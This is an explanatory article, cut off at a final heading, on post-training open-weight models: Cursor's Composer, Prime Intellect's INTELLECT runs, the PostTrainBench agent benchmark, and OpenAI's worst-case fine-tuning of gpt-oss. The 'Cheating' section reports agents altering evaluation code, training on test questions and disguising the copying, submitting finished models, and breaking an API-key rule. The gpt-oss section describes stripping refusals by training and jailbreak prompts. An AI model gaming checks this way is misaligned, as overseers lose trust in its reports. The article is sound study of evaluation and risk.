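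| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench | Price per million input / output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | $0.50 / $2.50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) | $5 / $25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) | $2.50 / $15 |

The size of Cursor's improvement over its base model depends heavily on the test. Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base model on CursorBench and 11 to 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored only 0.7 points above the result Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5. CursorBench suits Composer well because Cursor's staff supplied the tasks, ran them in the editor that Composer trained in, and used them to guide development throughout. Public tests have other problems, such as small tasks. The median SWE-bench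 task requires changing 7 to 10 lines of code, compared with 181 on CursorBench.

In July 2026, Cursor published results for a revised CursorBench and included Moonshot's later models. Each row shows the result at the highest effort setting Cursor listed.

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | $11.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | $4.37 |
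| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.6% | $3.11 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7% | $1.92 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.6% | $1.27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 |

Moonshot gained 21 points between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code, enough to match Composer 2 within about four months of Composer 2's release. Cursor gained 31 points over Kimi K2.5 with Composer 2.5, so on this benchmark an outside company improved on the model more than its developer did with later models. Part of Cursor's lead probably comes from training for its own editor, which Moonshot was not doing.

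Composer 2.5 also did well when evaluated outside Cursor. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and first on a set of hard software problems. Composer 2.5 was therefore close to the best closed models at coding when it came out, but it did not overtake them overall. By July, Fable 5 was almost 10 points ahead on CursorBench.

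Composer's clearest advance is in price. On CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored about a point less than GPT-5.5 at an eighth of the cost per task. The costs use list prices, and Cursor sets the price of its own model, so they may not reflect what the models cost to run. Cursor's default is a faster version that costs six times as much per input and output token.

Composer did not advance the open-weight frontier, because Cursor did not release the weights. VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* found no sign that Composer 2 was available outside the editor. Others can use the published methods, but they would have to pay to repeat the training.

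Cursor also stopped relying on other companies' weights. SpaceX acquired Cursor, whose next model would be trained from scratch with ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Composer models, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. By November 2026, the models menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, offered Grok and no longer mentioned Composer. Post-training gave Cursor a competitive product before it could afford to pretrain its own model.

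Fireworks, which generated Composer 2's training attempts, has also post-trained open weights under its own name. Sebastian Raschka cites its Ember-1 as an example of post-training that makes reasoning more token-efficient. This also lowers the price of using a model, because customers pay by the token and a model that reaches the same answer in half the tokens costs half as much.

### Why reinforcement learning tolerates slow links

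When many machines pretrain one model together, each computes a change to every weight from its share of the text. The machines must combine these changes before taking the next step. For a model with 32 billion parameters, each exchange involves about 60 gigabytes, which takes 14 minutes at 590 megabits per second, a good home connection. Over a run of 100,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take more than two and a half years.

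Machines can instead train separately for many steps and combine their results only occasionally. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods can reduce communication by up to a factor of 100. Prime Intellect had trained its 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on community machines across three continents (Sacra, *Prime Intellect*). But the amount of data exchanged grows with the size of the model and can still delay training.

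Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts, which each machine can do without communicating with the others. It needs a copy of the weights and a list of problems, and it sends back text. A batch of 4,096 attempts of 10,000 tokens each is roughly 160 megabytes, about 1/400 the size of the weights. Generating text also takes less memory than training, so consumer graphics cards can contribute.

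The new weights still have to reach every machine after each update, but machines keep generating attempts with the old weights while the new ones download. These attempts therefore come from a slightly earlier version of the model than the one they train. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned as well from attempts up to four updates old as from fresh ones.

The advantage should grow as tasks get harder. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the machines have to generate about a hundred attempts for each success it can learn from, while the training step stays about the same size.

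### INTELLECT-2 on volunteers' machines

INTELLECT-2 put this into practice in spring 2025. Volunteers generated the attempts on whatever hardware they had, while Prime Intellect's own cluster updated the weights. The volunteers' machines did about four and a half times as much computation as the cluster. Sending out new weights took 14 minutes on average. In one of the two main runs, a checked batch of attempts was ready about 22 minutes later. Each update took the cluster about as long, so it was seldom idle.

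A volunteer could cheat by running a smaller model or choosing easy problems, so the system had to check their work. Each machine sent its text along with a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity. A trusted computer then ran the text through the real model and compared fingerprints. Checking the text this way is up to 100 times faster than writing it, because a model can read all the tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. To keep volunteers from choosing easy problems, the system assigned problems using a formula based on the machine's address and the training step.

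The starting model was QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained heavily with reinforcement learning. After two weeks of experiments, the gains were small.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The gains on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond each amount to about one question or less. The model also didn't learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length. INTELLECT-2 did not move the frontier by any of the three meanings, but it showed that volunteers' machines can do most of the work of a reinforcement learning run.

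Jaghouar and colleagues think the base model was part of the problem. QwQ-32B became unstable sooner than DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, although both descend from Qwen2.5. The researchers suspect that earlier reinforcement learning makes further rounds harder. If so, outsiders will have more difficulty training most current open-weight models, which have already been through a great deal of it. They can avoid this by starting from a model that has had less reinforcement learning, if the developer publishes one.

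### INTELLECT-3 on one cluster

Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, by post-training the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-4.5-Air, had published both the base version and its own post-trained version. This allows an unusually direct comparison between an outsider's post-training and the developer's.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of work, including preliminary experiments, on a cluster of 512 H200 graphics processors. The paper gives no cost, but if the whole cluster ran throughout, the work would have used about 750,000 processor-hours and cost about $2.2 million at $3 an hour.

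The team first fine-tuned the base model on several million examples, many of them with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, web research and software repair. About three quarters of the processors generated attempts at these tasks, and the rest trained the model on them. The system replaced the weights in the middle of attempts, so a long answer could begin with one version of the model and end with another. Each step took 25 minutes, and would have taken more than twice as long if the system had waited for every attempt to finish.

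| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai's version) | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 92.0 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 90.3 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.4 | 73.3 | 78.8 | 77.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.9 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 75.3 |

INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's version on all six tests. Its leads in mathematics and programming are substantial, but its lead on GPQA Diamond amounts to two questions. The 8-point lead on MMLU-Pro is surprising because Zhang and colleagues found that post-training hardly raises scores on that test. Part of that lead may come from how the test setup extracted the models' answers, since gpt-oss-120b, a capable model, scored only 67.1 in the same comparison. INTELLECT-3 also outscored its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, in mathematics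 and programming, but not on the two hardest tests of scientific knowledge.

Z.ai had meanwhile released GLM-4.6, which is more than three times as large as INTELLECT-3 and did better on five of the six tests. INTELLECT-3 was therefore one of the best models of its size but not the best open-weight model. Its scores were still rising when training stopped, so more compute would probably have helped.

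Unlike Cursor, Prime Intellect released its work publicly. *INTELLECT-3* reports that the company published the weights, training software, datasets and practice tasks. Other developers outside the frontier labs can therefore build on them. INTELLECT-3 is still the latest model that Sacra lists for Prime Intellect. In May 2026, the company opened Lab, a service that lets customers run this kind of training themselves.

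INTELLECT-3 was trained on a single cluster, so it was not a distributed run in the engineering sense. For Composer 2, Cursor updated the weights in one place but generated the model's attempts at tasks in data centers across the United States and Europe. Each update changed the model so little that Cursor could send only the differences, a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Still, these were professional data centers under contract. Of these runs, only INTELLECT-2 relied on strangers' machines, and even there one company controlled the updates.

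### The same stages on a single machine

At the low end of the range, *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how one researcher took Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model through all the main stages of post-training in a matter of weeks. Siri, who works at Pluralis, a decentralized training company, used a single machine with eight A100 graphics processors, which costs about $2,700 a week at $2 per processor-hour. The recipe and most of the data came from SmolLM3, an open project by Hugging Face.

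| After this stage | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 23% | 13% |
| Further training on reasoning text | 34% | 26% | 15% |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 36% | 27% | 46% |
| Training on preferred answers | 37% | 21% | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 72% | 27% | 57% |

Each training stage mostly improved the skill it targeted. Instruction fine-tuning tripled the instruction-following score, and reinforcement learning doubled the school mathematics score. The small model's scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, never rose clearly above the 25% expected from guessing.

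The finished model followed instructions better than Meta's post-trained version, which scored 47% on IFEval. Meta released that version in 2024, before the open recipes existed, so the difference reflects progress in public methods more than a weakness at Meta. The finished model's 72% on school mathematics is far below the frontier in 2026, even among small models. VibeThinker-3B, which has three times as many parameters and a much better base model, solves most competition problems.

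## PostTrainBench: AI agents that post-train models

Post-training takes expertise as well as compute. Siri spent weeks taking a 1-billion-parameter model through stages that others had already documented, and Prime Intellect's team needed two months for INTELLECT-3. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoTrainess* that, besides writing code, somebody has to plan the experiments, build suitable training data, keep long jobs running, test the intermediate models and track the results. If AI agents could do all this, people with compute but no expertise could post-train models too. PostTrainBench tests how well agents do it without human help.

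### Ten hours on one graphics processor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and one H100 graphics processor for ten hours. It supplied no starter code or training data, and nobody answered questions during the run. The agent could use any method, as long as it did not train on the test questions, change the evaluation software or fine-tune a model other than the one provided.

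The four base models were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, whose names end with their sizes in billions of parameters. With seven benchmarks, that makes 28 runs per agent. Each run costs up to $30 in processor time, plus fees for the agent.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The base model had solved none of the 20 problems in a first check. The agent collected about 200,000 examples and started a training job that would have taken almost 15 hours, but it timed out after nearly six. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, repaired a missing configuration file and trained a model that solved 28.7% of problems. A final round on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%, and the agent's fees for the run came to $4.62.

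To combine the benchmarks into one score, Rank and colleagues average each agent's results over the four base models and give benchmark i the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (instructᵢ − baseᵢ),

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. Here baseᵢ is the untrained models' average score and instructᵢ is the average for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Benchmarks on which the developers gained little therefore count for more, and a point on AIME 2025 is worth three times as much as a point on function calling. Matching the developers on any one benchmark adds the same 6.2 points to the total.

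### Scores from March to November 2026

The table compares the best agent in the March paper with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose later official results appear in *TrainExplorer* (2026). All scores are percentages, averaged over the four base models.

| Benchmark | Weight | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 23% | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
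| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22% | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench, easier questions (health advice) | 18% | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 11% | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9% | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 9% | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 7% | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
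| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 followed Claude Opus 4.6 in March with 21.6% and 21.4%. These scores are about three times the base models' 7.5%, but much of the gain came from drawing out abilities the base models already had. The base models got 8.5% on GPQA, where guessing would get 25%, because they often failed to answer in the required format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models' average rose to 18.1% without any training. Claude Opus 4.6's entire lead over that figure came from function calling. On AIME, GSM8K, HealthBench and HumanEval, the models it trained did no better than the base models with examples.

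The later gains are harder to explain this way. The models that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained scored 64.0% on HumanEval and 69.5% on GSM8K, while the base models with worked examples scored 31.5% and 45.0%. On AIME the difference was still only 2.4 points, less than one problem out of 30.

Progress has been fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. Version 1.1 of the benchmark, released in July, makes cheating harder. *TrainExplorer* lists eight official results for general-purpose agents, led by GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.2%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 32.9% and Kimi K3 at 32.0%. In March the best agent had closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the versions post-trained by their developers, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66% of it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini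 3.1 Pro appear in both sets of results, and their scores changed by little more than a point, so the new scoring explains little of the rise. *TrainExplorer* leaves out newer agents such as Claude Fable 5, so the current record may be higher.

Open-weight agents improved even more. The best one in March, GLM-5, scored 13.9%, less than half of Kimi K3's later score. Somebody who wants to post-train a model no longer needs a closed company's agent or permission.

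### Where agents beat the developers

The March paper describes three cases in which an agent's model outscored the developer's version:

- On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's version scored 67%.
- An agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same benchmark, while Hugging Face's version scored 84%.
- An agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 33% on GPQA, while Google's version scored 31%.

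The GPQA result is weak evidence. The two models differ by about nine of the set's 448 questions, which could easily be chance, especially as the researchers picked this case from many runs. The function-calling results are much stronger. By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, an agent was beating the developers' versions by an average of 9 points across all four base models.

Function calling suits a ten-hour run. The model gets a request and a description of a function, and has to write one call with exactly the right values. An agent can find many examples of this online and check the results automatically. It can also ignore the model's other abilities. Google had to produce a model that converses, reasons, writes code, handles many languages and refuses harmful requests, and training for one of these can weaken another. If ten hours of training on function calls made Gemma-3-4B worse at conversation,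 the agent's score would not drop.

Agents remain far behind on creative writing and competition mathematics, where there is no simple format to learn. Some of their gains may also come from selection, because they can run the target benchmark as often as they like during the ten hours and submit the version that scored best.

### What the agents lacked

Nearly all the agents in the March paper relied on fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after a first round of fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 3%. Many agents stopped early, some after two or three hours. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could fairly easily reach scores of around 30% by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought agents would probably need distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods to approach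 the developers' 51.1%.

Some agents have since used distillation, which the rules allow if the teacher runs locally. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger teacher in 10 of its 28 runs, mostly for health advice and creative writing, and that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Agents also tend to stick with their first strategy. In *TrainExplorer*, Claude Code changed its training objective or data source from one training run to the next only 9.5% of the time. The TrainExplorer system chooses strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the process at a time to isolate the effect of each change. It switched strategy 37.5% of the time. Running the open-weight model GLM-5.2, it scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Code with the same model.

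*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested more directly whether agents lack practical experience by giving an agent a journal of its experiments, a library of training recipes and known pitfalls, and a second agent to diagnose failures. On three benchmarks, the agent closed 75% of the gap to the developer's version, up from 49% when it worked alone. Much of the missing skill can apparently be written down, and anyone's agent can use it once somebody publishes it.

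Training can also put the skill into a model's weights. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single H100, on records of successful post-training sessions by stronger models. Before fine-tuning, it completed a training run in only 15 of the 28 settings. Afterwards it completed one in all 28, and its score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's in the same setup. Part of the gain may be specific to the benchmark, because the practice tasks closely resembled it.

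### Cheating

In early trials, one agent altered the evaluation software to raise its score, and another downloaded the developer's finished model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and added an AI judge, built on GPT-5.1 Codex, that reads the code from each run. If the judge finds test data in the training set or a forbidden model, the run gets the base model's score.

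Agents kept breaking the rules in the later runs, where the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded the whole GPQA test, repeated it ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Other agents copied test problems into their scripts and labeled them synthetic. Claude Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in copied problems, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished model and said so in its code.

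One case looks more like forgetting. The agents were allowed to use their OpenAI API key only for evaluation. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. At around hour seven, after a series of failed training attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the model could see.

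Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score in March and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. The researchers take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags. Eight of Claude Opus 4.6's flags were on HumanEval, which it attempted only 12 times. If each flag was for a different run, two thirds of those runs were given the base model's score as a penalty, which would help explain its poor result there.

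The judge can also miss things. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL's test questions, which the dataset's publishers had put in a subset labeled "train". The same agent trained the model that scored 89% on BFCL. That run presumably passed the check, but the SmolLM3 result and the later averages are safer evidence that agents can beat developers at function calling.

### Who could post-train a large model

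A rising score would mean more people can adapt a small model to a narrow task that a program or another model can grade. An attempt already costs less than $50, and the user needs to know little more than how to start the agent. Under the tiers described earlier, ordinary users could then do some of what only skilled developers can do now.

The score is much weaker evidence about large models, because the base models have at most 4 billion parameters and each run uses only one processor. PostTrainBench does not test whether an agent could run a cluster like the one used to train INTELLECT-3. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, argues that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes, and a better agent would not provide those resources.

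Trial and error also gets more expensive with scale. In tests by Gao and colleagues, only 108 of GPT-5.5's 522 training attempts improved on the model it already had. A failed attempt on one H100 wastes a few dollars, but an hour on INTELLECT-3's 512 processors costs about $1,500, at $3 per processor. An agent that needs five attempts for each improvement may therefore be far too wasteful for a large run, even if a hobbyist could accept it. This may become less of an obstacle, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improved its model in almost half of its attempts.

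If agents learn to manage large runs, organizations that can pay for a cluster but lack an experienced team would benefit first. The number of such organizations depends on the price of compute, which PostTrainBench holds fixed. They would also need a model that does more than score well on one test, but each PostTrainBench run optimizes for a single benchmark, and nobody checks whether the resulting model is still useful for anything else or still refuses harmful requests. An agent could reach the developers' 51.1% with 28 separate specialists and still be unable to build one good general assistant.

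## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

A developer can also deliberately train a model toward one dangerous skill to find out what other people could do with its weights. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. gpt-oss consists of two open-weight reasoning models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and OpenAI ran the test on the larger one.

Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. The OpenAI researchers therefore trained gpt-oss themselves to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

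OpenAI had to do the worst-case fine-tuning before release because it could not recall the weights afterwards. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month by the time of Casper, O'Brien and colleagues' *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI research because it was far from High there and they did not expect fine-tuning to change that.

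### An adversary with a lab's resources

The imagined adversary has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a compute budget of perhaps several million dollars, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That limit has more to do with skill than money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost $4 million to $6 million, about what the adversary could spend.

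Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, without lowering its general science scores. They then trained separately for biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained the model on expert-level tasks while it searched the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into a system or decode data to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release any of the resulting models.

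The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals. They did not fine-tune the three open-weight models or give them a browser, but they used jailbreak prompts to get around refusals.

### Biology: refusals, browsing and added training

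The biology results come from four tests. One consists of multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people normally learn only by working in the field. Another requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, contain questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench uses 52 that experts wrote down from their own work and that are not online. All scores are percentages.

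| Model | Practical knowledge | Long answers | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| … with refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| … and with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| … and with added biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
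| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, without refusals, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The released model scored zero on the long answers because it always refused. Removing refusals raised that score to 62.5% by making available what the model already knew, without adding new knowledge. Scores on the other three tests, which contain few questions that look harmful, rose or fell only slightly.

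Browsing raised the four scores by an average of 4.2 points, with the largest gain, 8.4 points, on practical knowledge. The added biology training raised them by about half as much, an average of 2.2 points. The two effects can't be fully separated, because the reinforcement learning also taught the model to use the browser better. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals.

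The most expensive and skilled part of the work therefore added the least. An attacker with far less money than the study assumed could reach most of the worst-case capability by removing the refusals and giving the model web access. Similarly, in INTELLECT-2, further training hardly improved the mathematics performance of a model that had already received extensive reinforcement learning. Gpt-oss had also received extensive reinforcement learning before release, and Wallace and colleagues did not expect dramatic gains from more.

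The fully tuned gpt-oss scored 11 and 6.5 points below o3 on the two laboratory tests, and about the same as o3 on long answers. It is unclear which model did better on practical knowledge, because the study's text has gpt-oss a point ahead, while the chart and the model card show o3 ahead.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran further tests and found a smaller difference. The tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average across four automated tests, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI reports that when SecureBio also considered manual testing and longer tasks, it judged the model less reliable and less thorough than o3. It is therefore fair to describe the model as below o3 overall, though not on every test.

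Of the four open-weight models compared, the tuned gpt-oss was the strongest overall. It beat the best of the other three by 7.3 points on TroubleshootingBench, 4.4 on ProtocolQA and 1.1 on practical knowledge, and trailed by 5.3 on long answers. But it had a browser and extra training, which the others lacked. With refusals removed and no browser, gpt-oss trailed the best of them on every test except TroubleshootingBench. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was.

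### Cybersecurity: almost no change

In cybersecurity, none of the three changes made much difference. The released model never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. When given a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Training on 264 challenges raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. The tuned model scored 3 points below o3.

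The researchers also ran five exercises in simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Every model, including o3, scored zero without help.

Many of the failures occurred because the model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, or gave up too early on approaches that were working. These problems had little to do with security. The model's earlier training had already covered this kind of work in general, and further training on a few hundred security challenges did not fix these problems.

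Wallace and colleagues tried other ways of getting more out of the model. They fine-tuned it on successful solutions from a stronger model, and they had it propose several next steps and choose the best. Nothing gained more than four percentage points. They also estimated what sheer repetition could achieve, using a variant of the pass@k formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. With α = 1, the attempts are independent. With α = 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. The researchers estimated from their fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live system, hundreds of failures would probably attract attention.

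### From the scores to the release

The case for release that these results support has four premises:

1. An adversary could not get much more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.
2. The tests track the ability to cause real harm, so a model that scores below o3 is less dangerous than o3.
3. O3 itself is below the High level.
4. Other open-weight models were already about as capable.

If the first three hold, even a maliciously tuned gpt-oss is below High. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and reached that conclusion. If, in addition, other open-weight models were about as capable, the release added little risk beyond what existing tools already posed. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release but did not settle it, since OpenAI also weighs threat models and available safeguards.

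### Whether OpenAI tried hard enough

OpenAI used its own best reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers could match. The alternatives it tried in cybersecurity and majority voting over many answers in biology both added almost nothing. The model seems to be near its limit, at least for methods of this kind.

But Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and had gaps, including no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, though other researchers have improved results by splitting work among several agents. They also did not try more pretraining, which might add knowledge that reinforcement learning cannot. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made a similar point in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*. He thought OpenAI had done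 a reasonable job for a low- or moderate-effort attempt that did not include research into how to draw out biological ability.

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked most urgent. It trained the model further on its weakest skill, reported refusals separately from other failures, and added TroubleshootingBench, a test whose answers could not have leaked. It declined to rerun every test with the model choosing among several attempts, saying partial trials suggested the gain would be small.

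According to METR (2025), its review was limited to recommendations that were feasible within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask whether it should release the weights at all. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR also points out that the study did not consider an actor with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. Cursor made Composer by putting several times the original training compute into another developer's open weights. It did not publish the resulting weights, but another company might.

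Fine-tuning may also add more to models that have a gap in their knowledge. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, used adversarial fine-tuning on an open model trained on genetic sequences and restored an ability that its developers had tried to keep out by filtering the training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports similar results for this class of model. OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data, but the model's biology scores were in line with those of a comparable model with less filtering, so there may have been little missing knowledge to restore. The small effect of added training on gpt-oss therefore may not hold for other models.

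### What the tests measure

Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They measure whether a model can answer questions about laboratory procedures, while a person making a weapon would have to carry them out. A commenter with laboratory experience argued on Greenblatt's post that much of the necessary skill is physical and hard to write down, such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample, and that existing tests therefore reveal little about the true risk. OpenAI conceded a version of this in a statement on its preparations for more capable models in biology, saying that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how somebody would develop a weapon and cannot definitively predict misuse.

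Test scores could understate or overstate the risk. A model that is worse than experts at finding faults in a procedure might still save a novice months of reading. A model that scores well can also be unreliable in use. Without a browser, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and another commenter thought it posed almost no risk because it fabricated so often. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison ignores such differences.

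The more immediate weakness is the claim that o3 was below High, which depended heavily on one test. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, replying that no other test provided the same signal. TroubleshootingBench later gave the same result, with every model scoring below the experts. Two tests now support the conclusion, but both measure the same skill.

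METR also asked OpenAI to state what a model would have to score to count as High. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process, and later said that it has internal thresholds for biology, set in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds or the reasons for them. METR considered this the only one of its six urgent recommendations that OpenAI had not fully carried out. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of the tests, but not that o3 itself was below the threshold for High.

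Greenblatt put the chance that o3 would in retrospect meet the criteria for High at about 35%, and the chance for gpt-oss at about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but they are a reasonable reading of the evidence. O3 also came out not long before OpenAI began treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. That was in July 2025, a few weeks before the release of gpt-oss.

### A baseline that moves

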